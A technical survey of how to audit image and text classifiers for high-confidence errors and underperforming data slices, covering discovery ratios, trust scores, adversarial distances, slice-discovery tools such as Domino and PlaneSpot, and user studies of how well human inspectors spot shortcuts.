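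What should worry a team is overconfidence, where the classifier is wrong more often than its scores imply. Maurer and Bennette measure it with the standardized discovery ratio, which they adapted from a statistic that compares the deaths in a group of patients with the number expected from their initial risk. For a set $Q$ of queried cases,

$$\text{SDR} = \frac{\text{number of wrong labels in } Q}{\sum_{q\in Q}(1-c_q)}$$

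The ratio divides the number of errors found by the number that the confidence scores predict. If an auditor queries 50 cases with a mean confidence of 0.9, the scores predict $50 \times 0.1 = 5$ errors, so finding 9 gives a ratio of $9/5 = 1.8$. If another auditor queries 50 cases with a mean confidence of 0.7 and finds 15 errors, the ratio is only 1, because the scores predict $50 \times 0.3 = 15$.

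A ratio of 1.8 from 50 queries can still be luck. If each of the 50 labels independently had a 10% chance of being wrong, nine or more errors would occur about 6% of the time. The ratio also becomes unstable when confidence is close to 1. A quarter of the errors that people found in Beat the Machine had a confidence of 100%, and the ratio's denominator would be zero for a set containing only such cases.

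*Harnessing Adversarial Distances to Discover High-Confidence Errors* (Bennette, Maurer and Sisti, 2020) compares the number of errors found with the number implied by the classifier's confidence scores. It proves that if the queried cases are a large random sample and the expected ratio of found to implied errors is above 1, the classifier is overconfident for at least some range of scores. The proof does not apply to cases chosen by a search, because they are not a random sample.

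Suppose a classifier labels 100 photographs as cats with a confidence of 0.9, and 10 of them are dogs, so it is perfectly calibrated at that level. Suppose all 10 dogs are among the 20 photographs with a pale background. A search that picks those 20 finds 10 errors where the scores predict 2, a ratio of 5. An auditor would want to know that the classifier is badly overconfident about photographs with pale backgrounds, even though it is not overconfident on average.

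Maurer and Bennette built a search around this idea. Its utility borrows from the problem of where to build warehouses so that customers are close to one, known as facility location:

$$W = \sum_{q\in S}\log\frac{1}{1-c_q} \;-\; \frac{1}{n}\sum_x \min_{q\in S} d(x,q)$$

The first part gives a reward for each error found, which rises from 1.05 at a confidence of 0.65 to 4.6 at 0.99. The second part is the average distance from a case in the pool to the nearest error found, so it penalises errors that are bunched together. To choose the next query, the search fits a logistic regression to the labels collected so far and uses it to predict which other cases the classifier got wrong.

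The reward does not fully remove the search's bias towards low-confidence cases. For a calibrated classifier, the average reward for a query is the chance of an error times the reward for finding one, which is $0.35 \times 1.05 = 0.37$ at a confidence of 0.65 and $0.01 \times 4.6 = 0.05$ at 0.99. The search therefore gains little by querying confident cases until it has learned that some of them are more likely to be wrong than their confidence implies.

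The results depended on the confidence levels at which each classifier was overconfident. On the two sets of film snippets, most of the overconfidence was just above the threshold, and all the searches had similar discovery ratios. On the Amazon reviews and the photographs, the overconfidence was mainly at higher confidence levels, and the facility-location search typically did best. Its median discovery ratio on the photographs was 1.2 times that of Bansal and Weld's search and 1.6 times that of the bandit or of querying the least confident cases.

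### Ranking cases by suspicion

These searches all have to find some errors before they can guide the reviewer to others. With a small budget, a ranking that puts suspicious cases first from the start would be better. One option is to rank cases by the classifier's confidence, lowest first, but this puts the confident errors at the bottom.

Jiang, Kim and colleagues (2018), in *To Trust Or Not To Trust A Classifier*, rank cases by where they lie among labelled examples, such as the training data. They first discard the examples of each class that have few others nearby, since these may be outliers. The trust score of a new case is then

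$$\xi(x) = \frac{\text{distance to the nearest class other than the predicted one}}{\text{distance to the predicted class}}$$

If a classifier labels a photograph as a cat, but the photograph is 4 away from the nearest remaining cat and 2 away from the nearest dog, the prediction has a trust score of 2/4, or 0.5. A score below 1 means another class is closer than the predicted one, however confident the classifier was.

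Jiang and colleagues proved that, under certain conditions and with enough data, a sufficiently low trust score means that the classifier disagrees with the best possible classifier, which always chooses the most probable label. But even that classifier makes mistakes where the classes overlap, so a prediction with a high trust score can still be wrong.

On five small tabular datasets, trust scores identified both correct and incorrect labels more precisely than confidence did, for neural networks, random forests and logistic regressions. The advantage shrank as the classifier became more accurate. Trust scores offered little or no improvement on collections of small images, and the result was essentially negative on the collection with 100 classes. For the images, the researchers measured distances between the neural network's internal representations instead of between pixels, and the choice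 of layer made little difference.

Trust scores may also miss errors caused by biased training data. If every dog in the training photographs is black, a white dog may well be closer to the white cats than to any dog. It would then get a high trust score as a cat, and the auditor would have no reason to look at it.

Bennette, Maurer and Sisti use a different sign of trouble, which needs no labels at all. They measure how much an image has to change before the classifier changes its label. A program starts with a heavily altered version that already gets a different label, then reduces the alterations step by step while keeping the new label. Let $\text{MAE}(x,x')$ be the average change per pixel between the original image $x$ and the final version $x'$. The adversarial distance is

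$$\text{AdvDist}(x) = \text{MAE}(x,x') - F(c_x)$$

where $F(c_x)$ is the typical change for images with the same confidence. If images with a confidence of 0.95 usually need a change of 4 units per pixel and one of them needs only 1, its adversarial distance is −3. The auditor reads the images with the lowest values first. The idea is that the classifier may base such a label on a fragile feature, such as a pale background, while the image also contains good evidence for another label.

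They tested the new search on three image classifiers after calibrating the confidence scores on validation data. Each search made 50 queries, and the results were averaged over 1,000 random subsets of the test images. One classifier sorted photographs of cats and dogs but had seen no black cats in training. After 20 queries on this classifier, the new search had found four times as many errors as the confidence scores predicted, and after 50 it had still found more than twice as many. Random sampling, the bandit, querying the least confident cases, and Bansal and Weld's search each found about as many errors as predicted. The first errors the new search found were mostly dogs with light fur or on a light background. LIME explanations showed that the classifier used light patches as its main evidence for "cat", so a person could see what had gone wrong.

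Querying the least confident cases and Bansal and Weld's search both found more errors in total than the new search, because they picked cases where errors are common anyway. Random sampling is a fairer comparison, since it picked images with similar confidence to those the new search picked, and it found fewer errors than the new search.

The experiment also addresses the worry that a search will keep finding the same error. All the searches, including the bandit and random sampling, covered the pool about equally well, which Bennette and colleagues take as a sign that none of them was stuck in one area. But they measured the distance from each image to the nearest queried image, whether or not its label was wrong, so a search could do well on this measure and still find errors of only one kind.

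*Generalized Adversarial Distances to Efficiently Discover Classifier Errors* (Bennette, Dufek and colleagues, 2021) extends the method to other data with numerical features. It trains a neural network to imitate the classifier's confidence and uses that network to work out which direction to shift each case. On three datasets, the new search had higher discovery ratios than the bandit, Bansal and Weld's search, the facility-location search and random sampling. Its ratio was about 2 on speech sounds, but close to 1 on sentences about films, because that classifier had hardly any overconfidence to find.

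The facility-location search eventually caught up on the speech sounds, once it had found enough errors to learn from. The paper therefore suggests using adversarial distance for the first queries and a search that learns from labels for the rest, which seems sensible for an auditor with 120 labels. Imitating the classifier took 50,000 predictions, and according to the paper, the method will probably work less well when cases have many features. It also isn't clear what a small change means for a feature such as blood type.

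### Language models used as classifiers

These searches date from 2011 to 2021, and most of the classifiers in the experiments were small. A team today may instead prompt a language model to choose from a list of labels, and can use the probability the model assigns to its chosen label as the confidence score. The bandit and the facility-location search need only labels, scores and a way to compare cases, so they should work too. Adversarial distance is harder to apply, because changing one word in a sentence can change its true label. Small language models, which teams often choose for specialised tasks because they are cheap to run, tend to be less robust than large ones and are probably more prone to confident errors.

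An auditor may need to check a language model's scores before relying on a discovery ratio, the number of errors found divided by the number expected from the scores. Suppose a model labels 120 messages with a confidence of 0.999 each. The expected number of errors is 0.12, so a single error gives a ratio of 8.3. But even if the scores were exactly right, the chance of at least one error would be 11%. Checking whether 0.999 really means 99.9% takes thousands of labels.

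The dataset's labels can also be wrong. Most of the film-review sentences that disrupted active testing for Berrada and colleagues were mislabeled, and an auditor who only counted disagreements between the model and the dataset would have recorded them as unknown unknowns. As a classifier improves, label mistakes make up a larger share of its apparent confident errors, so somebody has to read each one before the team tries to fix the classifier.

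## Groups of cases on which the classifier does worse

A good average can hide a group of cases on which a classifier does much worse. Zech and colleagues warned that a classifier for collapsed lungs might learn to detect the chest drain that doctors use to treat the condition. In *Hidden Stratification Causes Clinically Meaningful Failures in Machine Learning for Medical Imaging* (2019), Oakden-Rayner, Carneiro and colleagues measured how much this problem affected one widely copied classifier, using a public collection of 112,120 chest X-rays from 30,805 patients. On the test images, the classifier's AUC for collapsed lungs was 0.87, in line with the published figure.

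| Collapsed lungs in the test set | Share of them | AUC | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| With a chest drain | 80% | 0.94 | 0.90 |
| Without a chest drain | 20% | 0.77 | 0.60 |

Patients with a drain are already being treated and are usually safe, while an untreated collapsed lung can kill. The classifier therefore did worst on the patients who most needed it, and the overall AUC mostly reflected its performance on patients with drains.

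Oakden-Rayner and colleagues call this hidden stratification, meaning that the data contain distinct subgroups nobody has labelled. The collection had a label for a collapsed lung but none for a drain, so a routine report could not have separated the two rows of the table. A radiologist noticed the pattern while looking through the classifier's mistakes, then labelled the test images for drains to measure it.

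A slice is a subset of the data whose members share a property that a person can name and use to decide whether a new case belongs, such as patients without a chest drain. A cluster, like the clusters of heatmaps described earlier, is a set of cases that an algorithm has grouped by similarity, and they may share no property that anyone can name. A demographic group, such as women over 60, is a slice defined by who the people are. Teams often check demographic groups because they have the records to do so and because worse performance there may be unfair, but a slice can also be defined by a property unrelated to demography, such as the absence of a drain.

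A classifier can also do worse on a slice without it mattering much. On X-rays of limbs, another classifier had an AUC of 0.91 for abnormal images overall and 0.76 for degenerative joint disease. Oakden-Rayner and colleagues thought this gap unlikely to harm patients, since the disease is rarely an urgent or unexpected finding. Someone who knows how the classifier will be used has to judge which gaps are important.

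A team that can list the groups that matter can label them in the test data and measure the classifier's performance on each. Oakden-Rayner and colleagues did this for a hip-fracture classifier with an AUC of 0.994. The classifier detected 98.1% of all fractures but 90.0% of the subtle ones. There were only 38 subtle fractures, so the 95% interval for the 90.0% figure is roughly 76% to 96%. A list covers only the groups its author thought of, and reading the classifier's mistakes helps only if the reader spots the pattern.

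Clustering can help the reader start looking for these groups. Oakden-Rayner and colleagues applied k-means, a standard clustering method, to the collapsed-lung cases. A drain was visible in 17% of the images in the cluster with many errors, compared with 84% in the cluster with few errors. On the limb X-rays, the same method barely separated the known subgroups.

### How Domino finds slices

Slice discovery methods search for groups on which a classifier does worse, without needing labels for those groups. *Domino* (Eyuboglu, Varma and colleagues, 2022) presents a three-step method of this kind.

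Domino first gives every case an embedding, a list of numbers that is similar for similar cases. For photographs it uses CLIP, which gives a photograph of a snowy road an embedding close to that of the phrase "a snowy road".

It then fits a mixture model, which treats the data as coming from several overlapping clusters. Each cluster $j$ has a typical embedding with some spread around it, a mix of true labels and a mix of predicted labels. For a case with embedding $z$, true label $y$ and predicted label $\hat{y}$, the model computes

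$$\sum_j P(S_j)\,P(z\mid S_j)\,\big[P(y\mid S_j)\,P(\hat{y}\mid S_j)\big]^{\gamma}$$

where $P(S_j)$ is the cluster's share of the data. The fitting procedure looks for clusters that make the product of these sums over all cases as large as possible. With $\gamma = 0$, this is ordinary clustering by similarity. A higher $\gamma$ favours clusters whose members share the same kind of error.

Suppose 90% of the cases in a cluster are positive but the classifier labels only 10% of them positive. With $\gamma = 1$, a missed positive fits this cluster nine times as well as a correctly labelled positive with the same embedding, because 0.9 × 0.9 is nine times 0.9 × 0.1. Eyuboglu and colleagues set $\gamma$ to 10, which raises the factor to $9^{10}$, or about 3.5 billion. They had found that when they appended each case's loss to its embedding, the loss had too little effect because the embedding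 contained so many other numbers.

Domino fits 25 clusters and returns those where the mix of predicted labels differs most from the mix of true labels. The cluster above would score $|0.1-0.9| + |0.9-0.1| = 1.6$ out of a possible 2. A cluster that is half missed positives and half false alarms would score 0, although every prediction in it is wrong. The high $\gamma$ makes such mixed clusters less likely.

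Finally, Domino describes each cluster with a phrase. It averages the embeddings of the cluster's members, subtracts the average embedding of their most common class, and looks for the phrase whose embedding is closest to the result. If the cluster contains stop signs in snow, subtracting the average stop sign embedding should leave something close to the embedding of "snow".

To test Domino, Eyuboglu and colleagues built 1,235 problems from photographs, chest X-rays and recordings of brain activity, each with a known failing slice. Some slices were rare in training, some were cases where a shortcut the classifier had learned failed, and some had many wrong labels. Domino found 36% of the slices, 12 percentage points more than earlier methods. On photographs, Domino's top description was the slice's exact name or a synonym in 35% to 41% of problems, depending on the type of slice.

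Rare slices were generally the hardest to find. Sorting photographs by true and predicted label and looking at each group is much simpler than using Domino's mixture model, and it was better at finding slices where a shortcut fails. An auditor can do this in a spreadsheet, and it seems sensible to try first.

Domino missed almost two thirds of the known slices, so an auditor can't take an empty result as evidence that a classifier has no failing group. Eyuboglu and colleagues warn that such tools could give a false sense of security. *The Spotlight* (2021), which presents an earlier method, says the method can show that a systematic error exists but can't prove that there is none.

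### Spotlight and PlaneSpot

Spotlight searches the embedding space for regions where the average loss is high, one region at a time. Each region must have a minimum size, or the search could shrink to a single example with high loss. Since the loss doesn't distinguish between types of error, a region can mix false alarms with misses.

PlaneSpot, from Plumb, Johnson and colleagues (2022), in *Towards a More Rigorous Science of Blindspot Discovery in Image Classification Models*, is closer to Domino.

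| Method | Embedding | What the search uses | What it returns first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Domino | A separate model such as CLIP | Embedding, true label and predicted label | Clusters whose true and predicted labels differ most |
| PlaneSpot | The classifier's last hidden layer, reduced to two dimensions | Embedding and the classifier's confidence | Clusters with the highest error rate times number of errors |
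| Spotlight | The classifier's final layers | Embedding and loss | The region with the highest average loss |

PlaneSpot ranks clusters by error rate times number of errors, which favours large groups. A cluster of 20 cases with 15 errors scores 0.75 × 15 = 11.25, while a cluster of 200 with 60 errors scores 0.3 × 60 = 18. This ranking suits a team that wants to remove as many errors as possible, but it can place a small group with dangerous errors low on the list.

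The choice of embedding limits what a method can find. *Revealing Hidden Failure Modes in Chest X-ray Classification via Spectral Domain Analysis* (2026) points out that training encourages a network to ignore differences irrelevant to the label, such as how the image was taken. If those differences still cause errors, clusters in the network's own embedding may not show them. Consistent with this, Eyuboglu and colleagues found that for photographs, the embedding of the classifier under test did nearly 15 points worse than CLIP on their main measure. The gap was much smaller for slices where a shortcut fails, presumably because a classifier that relies on a shortcut has to represent it somewhere.

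### Fifteen people and 60 slices

After finding a group of photographs, somebody still has to say what they have in common. *Where Does My Model Underperform?* (Johnson, Cabrera and colleagues, 2023) tested whether people who see these groups reach correct conclusions.

They trained a neural network to recognise objects in everyday photographs and chose five kinds of object: aeroplanes, trains, giraffes, skis and broccoli. For each kind, they took the top four slices each from Domino and PlaneSpot, and made four more by picking photographs at random from the network's errors. This gave 60 slices, 20 per method.

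The 15 participants were computer science students with some knowledge of machine learning. Each saw 12 slices, without being told which method had produced them. For each slice, they looked at up to 20 photographs, wrote a hypothesis such as "the model fails on broccoli on pizza", marked the photographs that matched it and rated how hard the hypothesis was to write. Three people saw each slice, and together the participants wrote 180 hypotheses.

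To check a hypothesis, the researchers used CLIP to rank photographs of the object by how well they fitted the description. They went through the top 80 and kept up to 40 that matched. They found at least 15 matching photographs for 136 hypotheses and left out the rest. A hypothesis counted as correct if the network's accuracy was more than 20 percentage points lower on the matching photographs than on a comparison sample of the same object.

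| Source of the slice | Correct hypotheses | Photographs matching the hypothesis, on average |
|---|---|---|
| Domino | 73% | 12.9 of 20 |
| PlaneSpot | 49% | 12.8 of 20 |
| Random errors | 35% | 8.8 of 20 |

Only the difference between Domino and random errors was statistically significant. Participants found the slices from both algorithms easier to describe than random errors, but half of the hypotheses they formed from PlaneSpot's slices were wrong.

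The number of matching photographs was almost unrelated to whether a hypothesis was correct. Among the two algorithms' hypotheses, 60% of those that matched at least 15 of the 20 photographs were correct, compared with 61% overall. This undermines the common practice of judging slice discovery methods by whether people can see what the members of a slice have in common.

Johnson and colleagues suspect that the algorithms return an unrepresentative sample of a real group. Suppose a network misses 30% of trains, both overall and in snow. If the pool has 60 photographs of trains in snow, the network misses the train in 18 of them. An algorithm that looks for similar photographs with many errors might return those 18 and two of the other 42. The network missed 90% of the trains in this sample, and every photograph shows snow, so anyone would blame the snow, even though the network does no worse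 in snow than elsewhere.

The three readers also disagreed about what they saw. They all gave the same hypothesis for only 25% of the 40 slices from the algorithms, and gave three different hypotheses for 30%. A team that asks one person to read its slices will therefore get one of several possible accounts.

The percentages depend on how the researchers checked the hypotheses. CLIP tends to retrieve clear, typical photographs, and the network recognised broccoli in 88% of the comparison sample but in only 58% of all broccoli photographs. The main conclusions held when the researchers checked the hypotheses in two other ways. But Domino also uses CLIP to group photographs, which may have helped it here. The matching photographs apparently came from the same test images that the algorithms had searched, so the participant may already have seen some of them, which would make hypotheses look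 more accurate than they are.

### Failing groups that arise by chance

A search through many groups will find some bad ones even if the classifier is equally good on all of them. Suppose a classifier is wrong on 10% of cases, entirely at random, and somebody divides 4,000 cases into 200 arbitrary groups of 20. The chance that a given group contains at least five errors is

$$1 - \sum_{k=0}^{4}\binom{20}{k}\,0.1^{k}\,0.9^{20-k} \approx 0.043$$

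About nine of the 200 groups will therefore have an error rate of 25% or more. An auditor who sees only those nine will seem to have strong evidence that the classifier does worse on each of them, and will probably find something that the cases in each group have in common.

Groups found by slice discovery methods are more likely than arbitrary groups to have a high error rate by chance, because these methods use the errors to form the groups. A large $\gamma$ in Domino increases this risk. The risk is greatest for small groups, since chance alone will hardly ever produce a 25% error rate in a group as large as 2,000 cases when the true rate is 10%.

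The remedy is to test each hypothesis on new cases that were not used to form it. If the auditor draws 20 new cases for each of the nine groups, each group has a 4% chance of reaching five errors again, and there is about a two-in-three chance that none will. A real slice with an error rate of 30% would reach five errors 76% of the time. With 40 new cases per hypothesis and the same 25% cut-off, now ten errors, a false hypothesis passes 0.5% of the time and the real slice 80% of the time. A budget of 120 cases is enough to test three hypotheses this way.

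The auditor has to pick the fresh cases by the description alone. Sorting new data with Domino's fitted clusters would not work, because the clusters depend partly on the true and predicted labels and will group errors together again. Picking by description also solves the problem in the snow example, since a sample of trains in snow would include those the network detected.

Fresh cases can be hard to get. If a slice makes up 1% of the inputs, finding 40 members means checking about 4,000 inputs. A search tool such as CLIP can speed this up, but Johnson and colleagues found that it is biased towards typical photographs. The simplest precaution is to set aside part of the validation data before searching for slices.

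### Searching along dimensions chosen in advance

A team can avoid having to name clusters by defining the groups in advance. Some teams have to do this anyway. According to *Recommendations on compiling test datasets for evaluating artificial intelligence solutions in pathology*, evaluation on subsets is an important requirement for approval by the US Food and Drug Administration, and the test data need records that identify those subsets. But *Beyond Metadata* (2026) notes that clinically relevant failures do not always fall into groups that the developers' existing records identify.

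In *Detecting Systematic Weaknesses in Vision Models along Predefined Human-Understandable Dimensions*, Gannamaneni, Rao and colleagues (2025) generate the missing records automatically. Experts list the properties that matter for safety, CLIP labels every image for each property, and the search program SliceLine looks for the groups, defined by one or two properties, on which the model does worst. Even forty yes-or-no properties give 80 groups defined by one property and 3,120 defined by two.

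CLIP mislabels some photographs, which can make the classifier's error rate on a slice look lower than it is. Suppose CLIP labels 100 photographs as showing a hat, but only 60 of them do, and the classifier is wrong on 40 of the 100. If it is wrong on 5% of photographs without hats, two of its errors come from the 40 mislabelled photographs. The other 38 come from the 60 photographs with hats, so the true error rate for hats is 63%, not 40%. The method makes a correction like this after a person has checked 60 of CLIP's labels for each property.

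The researchers tested it on a publicly available classifier and 202,599 photographs of celebrities' faces. The correct answer was always "person", and the classifier was right 94.4% of the time. The seven worst slices the corrected search found all involved hats, probably because the classifier had labelled the hat instead of its wearer. The photographs also came with human labels, so the researchers could check the correction.

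| Slice | Error rate with CLIP's labels | Corrected error rate | Error rate with human labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Women with hats | 38% | 61% | 69% |
| People with hats and no beard | 33% | 69% | 51% |
| Young people with hats | 34% | 54% | 50% |

The correction overestimates the error rate in two of these rows. It assumes that the classifier is no more likely to err on images that CLIP has mislabelled than on other images, but Gannamaneni and colleagues found that this is not always true. They argue that overestimating an error rate is safer than underestimating it.

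They also ran Domino on the same photographs. Its top slice contained 11,726 images, with an error rate of 62%, and held 64% of all missed detections. They consider such a slice too broad to act on, since one cause is unlikely to explain so many errors. Hats do explain many errors, as people with hats who are not bald account for about 38% of the total. But Domino's slice overlapped little with the hat slices, and its description was too general to identify what else was in it.

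The comparison favours Gannamaneni and colleagues' own method, because they judged slices partly by how well these matched properties on the list. Domino might have found a real weakness that the list left out. Gannamaneni and colleagues acknowledge that their search can find weaknesses only along dimensions somebody has chosen. It would not have found the chest drain, for example, unless a doctor had thought of drains.

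In *HiBug2* (2025), GPT proposes the properties as well as tagging the data, and a program then searches through combinations of tags. *HiBug2* acknowledges that GPT sometimes assigns wrong tags but argues that a few of them will not change a slice's average. A larger number can distort it. In the hat example, the error rate for women with hats, measured with CLIP's labels, was little more than half its true value. GPT may well tag images better than CLIP does, but a team has to check a sample of the tags to find out.

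### Clustering only the mistakes

Two recent methods start with only the cases the classifier got wrong and look for patterns among them. *CB-SLICE* (Konforti, Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues, 2026) does this for concept bottleneck models. These models first predict properties that people understand, such as a bird's size and wing colour, and then predict the label from those properties alone. A wrong label must therefore come from a wrongly predicted property or from a mistake in predicting the label from the properties.

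CB-SLICE changes one predicted property at a time to find which ones affect the label most, and clusters the errors by those properties. It then reports the properties that contribute most to a case's placement in its cluster. The table covers one of the two ways of training the model, and gives the average share of a slice's ten most typical members that belonged to the known failing group.

| Data | Domino | HiBug2 | Spotlight | CB-SLICE |
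|---|---|---|---|---|
| Land and water birds | 62% | 25% | 0% | 83% |
| Faces | 64% | 40% | 10% | 84% |
| Cats and dogs | 86% | 50% | 13% | 91% |
| Pairs of handwritten digits | 41% | 50% | 5% | 100% |

CB-SLICE had a considerable advantage here because, in all four collections, the model had learned to predict the properties that defined the failing groups, such as a bird's background. A team that doesn't know its failing groups can't be sure that the properties its model predicts include the ones that define them. The team also needs labels for those properties and a concept bottleneck model, which may not be the classifier it wants to deploy.

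CB-SLICE's explanations are more informative than a phrase from CLIP. In one slice, the model mistook land birds for water birds, and CB-SLICE traced this mainly to the property "medium size", which the model had predicted wrongly. About 94% of the medium-sized birds in the data are water birds. The background can't fully explain the errors, since the model correctly labelled around 80% of land birds photographed on water. By contrast, Domino's description method produced "man" for a slice of women's faces. Konforti and colleagues warn that descriptions from a separate model can mislead because they aren't directly connected to how the classifier reached its label.

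Clusters made only of errors also can't show how often the classifier fails on a group, because they leave out the cases it got right. Twenty missed trains in snow are alarming if the data contain 25 such trains, but not if they contain 2,000.

*VISLIX* (Yan, Xuan and colleagues, 2025) presents a tool for object detectors, which locate objects in images. The tool clusters false alarms and misses by the appearance of the object and its surroundings. It then adds correct detections that lie close to a cluster and estimates precision and recall for the whole group.

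VISLIX uses language models to write its descriptions. One model asks questions about an image and another answers them, for up to ten rounds, after which the first summarises the likely cause of the error. In one example, a car detector mistook three barrels for a car, and the wider view showed that they were in a motorcycle's sidecar. VISLIX then combines these summaries into a description of the slice. The descriptions are still hypotheses, and a fluent description of a chance pattern may be harder to doubt than the images alone.

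VISLIX also lets experts type in a description of a group and see how well the detector does on it. Some participants in Johnson and colleagues' study had asked for something like this because they wanted to look at more photographs before settling on a hypothesis. An expert who suspects that snow is the problem can call up all the trains in snow, including those the detector found. The team still needs to run the query on images it has kept out of the search.

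## What human inspectors detect in the cases they are shown

However an auditor chooses the cases, a person still has to look at them and decide whether the classifier is fit to use. The step from "an inspector examined B cases and was satisfied" to "the classifier will do well in use" is an inference, just like the step from held-out accuracy, and it has its own premises:

1. The chosen cases contain a symptom of the fault.
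2. The inspector recognises the symptom.
3. The inspector's judgement predicts how the classifier will perform in use.

Suppose a classifier relies on a hospital tag that appears in 10% of X-rays, and an inspector looks at 20 chosen at random. There is an 88% chance that at least one has the tag. If the inspector has a 50% chance of noticing each tag, independently of the others, the chance of noticing at least one is 64%. With 120 X-rays, it rises to 99.8%.

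But people don't miss things independently. If half of all inspectors would find the tag suspicious at first sight and the other half never would, the chance of detection is 44% with 20 X-rays, and neither showing more X-rays nor choosing them better can raise it above 50%.

Inspectors can also notice something odd that has little effect on accuracy. In the slice study, students wrote clear descriptions of groups on which the classifier did little or no worse than elsewhere. An inspector can also find a real shortcut and misjudge how much it matters. Relying on newsgroup headers ruins a classifier's accuracy on web pages but does little harm in an archive of similar posts, and the explanations look the same in both cases.

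### Wolves and huskies

The best-known evidence that inspectors can recognise a shortcut comes from Ribeiro and colleagues, who deliberately trained a bad classifier to tell wolves from huskies. They hand-picked 20 training photographs so that every wolf was in snow and no husky was, and fitted a logistic regression to features from an early layer of Google's Inception network. On 60 other photographs, the classifier predicted "wolf" whenever there was snow or a light background at the bottom, whatever the animal's colour, position or pose.

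The inspectors were 27 graduate students who had taken at least one graduate course in machine learning. Each saw ten photographs with the classifier's labels, eight of which were correct. The two mistakes were a wolf without snow, labelled a husky, and a husky in snow, labelled a wolf. The students said whether they trusted the classifier to work well in the real world, why, and how they thought it told the animals apart. They then saw the same photographs with LIME explanations and answered the same questions. Three evaluators read the answers and decided by majority whether each student had named snow or the background.

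| | Before the explanations | After the explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Trusted the classifier | 10 of 27 | 3 of 27 |
| Named snow or the background as a possible feature | 12 of 27 | 25 of 27 |

The sample is small, but the result is unlikely to be due to chance. If seven students lost their trust and none gained it, and changes in either direction were equally likely, the probability of such a one-sided result would be under 2%.

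A bigger problem is that no control group looked at the photographs twice without explanations. Every student saw the explanations second, after thinking about how the classifier worked. Some might have spotted the snow just by looking at the same ten photographs again, and being asked the same questions again may have led some to think their first answers were wrong.

The explanations also changed fewer students' minds than the final figures suggest. Before seeing any, 17 students already distrusted the classifier and 12 had named snow, though all 12 had also guessed at other patterns. After seeing them, the students were much more certain that snow was the cause.

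In other respects the conditions were about as favourable as they could be. Snow is easy to see and name, and everyone knows it isn't part of a wolf. About half of the ten photographs must have shown it, and the set included one exception of each kind, which a random sample might not. The experiment also had no good classifier, so a student who became suspicious of any classifier on seeing its explanations would have given the right answer. The study therefore can't show how often explanations make people reject a classifier that works.

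### Reading mistakes without explanations

*You Are the Only Possible Oracle* (Groce, Kulesza and colleagues, 2014) describes the experiment in which, according to Ribeiro and colleagues, people missed the serious problems in 20 Newsgroups. The experiment is good evidence, but about a different task.

The 48 participants, none of them computer science majors, worked with a classifier that sorted messages into cars, motorcycles, computers and religion. It had learned from 120 messages and was 85% accurate. In each of four ten-minute sessions, a participant was given 200 messages, about 30 of them mislabelled, and marked labels as right or wrong. In three of the sessions, the program flagged messages that seemed likely to be mislabelled.

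| Messages the program pointed out | Mistakes found, out of 30 |
|---|---|
| None | 6.5 |
| Those with the fewest informative words | 10.0 |
| Those least like the training messages | 10.3 |
| Those with the lowest confidence | 12.2 |

People found nearly twice as many mistakes when the program directed them to the least confident labels. But the best way to choose which messages to point out depended on the mistake. One short message was a request for information about a group called Mission Aviation Fellowship. It belonged under religion, but the classifier confidently put it under computers. Most participants who had this message in their set found the mistake when the program drew their attention to it by pointing out messages with few informative words (19 of 23). Fewer did when the program pointed out messages with low-confidence labels (9 of 24).

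Participants' verdicts were sometimes wrong, even on this simple task. The labels they firmly approved matched the message's original newsgroup 94% of the time, and their firm rejections were right 77% of the time.

But Groce and colleagues asked people to find mislabelled messages, which a person can do perfectly without considering what the classifier relies on. This search also rarely turns up the headers, so the failure to notice them is weak evidence that people can't detect a shortcut in raw cases. Ribeiro and colleagues point out that many researchers unwittingly published classifiers for this collection that would not work on other text. That is stronger evidence, because those researchers had both the knowledge and a reason to check.

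### Inspectors who do not know what to look for

The students in the wolf experiment had to explain how the classifier worked, which was a strong hint to look for a trick. *Post Hoc Explanations May Be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation* (Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues, 2022) tested whether explanations help people who haven't been warned about shortcuts. Its 200 participants, about half of whom had trained a machine learning model before, judged classifiers of dog breeds, some of which relied on a shortcut that the researchers had planted. The researchers told one group about possible shortcuts but not the other.

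Participants saw either the labels alone or the labels with one of three kinds of explanation:

- SmoothGrad makes a heatmap of the pixels that most affect the label. It averages the result over many slightly noisy copies of the image.
- TCAV measures how strongly a class depends on a concept that a person has chosen, such as floppy ears. The person supplies images that show the concept, and the method finds the direction in the network's internal representation that separates them from other images. It then calculates how much the class score changes in that direction.
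- Influence functions rank the training images by how much each one affected the network's result on the image in question.

Participants rated how likely they were to recommend deploying the classifier, from 1 ("definitely not") to 5 ("definitely"). The table gives the median ratings.

| What participants saw | Good classifier, uninformed | Good classifier, informed | Bad classifier, uninformed | Bad classifier, informed |
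|---|---|---|---|---|
| Labels only | 4 | 3 | 4 | 4 |
| SmoothGrad | 4 | 4 | 3 | 3 |
| TCAV | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Influence functions | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |

No kind of explanation led uninformed participants to reject the bad classifier. Among informed participants, only those who saw TCAV scores rejected it.

The explanations did lower uninformed participants' ratings of the bad classifier, from 4 with labels alone to 3 with any of the explanations, and the researchers report these differences as statistically significant. With SmoothGrad and TCAV, participants also rated the good classifier higher than the bad one. With influence functions, they rated both 3, so those explanations made them more cautious without helping them tell the classifiers apart.

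Still, a rating of 3 is the middle of the scale, and a company whose reviewers all answered 3 would have little reason to cancel a launch. A one-point difference between medians may not mean much either, since informed participants who saw only labels rated the bad classifier higher than the good one, 4 to 3.

The crowd workers who judged the newsgroup classifiers did better, but they could compare two classifiers side by side. Adebayo and colleagues conclude that explanations can confirm a visible shortcut that someone already suspects, which would also account for many published successes.

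### Why cases without the shortcut reveal little

An explanation can show a shortcut only if the case contains the feature the shortcut relies on. Suppose a network's score for "this hand belongs to a child before puberty" is 0.1, plus 0.3 if the bones look young and 0.6 if the X-ray has a hospital tag. LIME can't remove a tag that isn't there, so its explanation of an untagged X-ray will list only the bones, with a weight of 0.3, which is what an inspector would hope to see.

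The inspector also has to choose the right class to explain. If the classifier uses the tag as evidence for "before puberty", an explanation of another class's score may not show this.

Adebayo and colleagues measured this on X-rays of hands, using networks that estimate a child's stage of development. They pasted a hospital tag onto the training images of one class, so that the network would learn to rely on it. In other versions, they used a pattern of stripes or blurred the background. To check that a network really relied on the planted signal, they added it to images that the network had put in some other class and counted how many moved to the linked class $j$:

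$$\text{spurious score} = P\big(f(x^{+}) = j \;\big|\; f(x) \neq j\big)$$

Here $x$ is an ordinary image and $x^{+}$ is the same image with the signal added. A network counted as bad if its score was above 0.85 and good if its scores for all signals and classes were below 0.1. An auditor who suspects a particular shortcut can run this test without using explanations.

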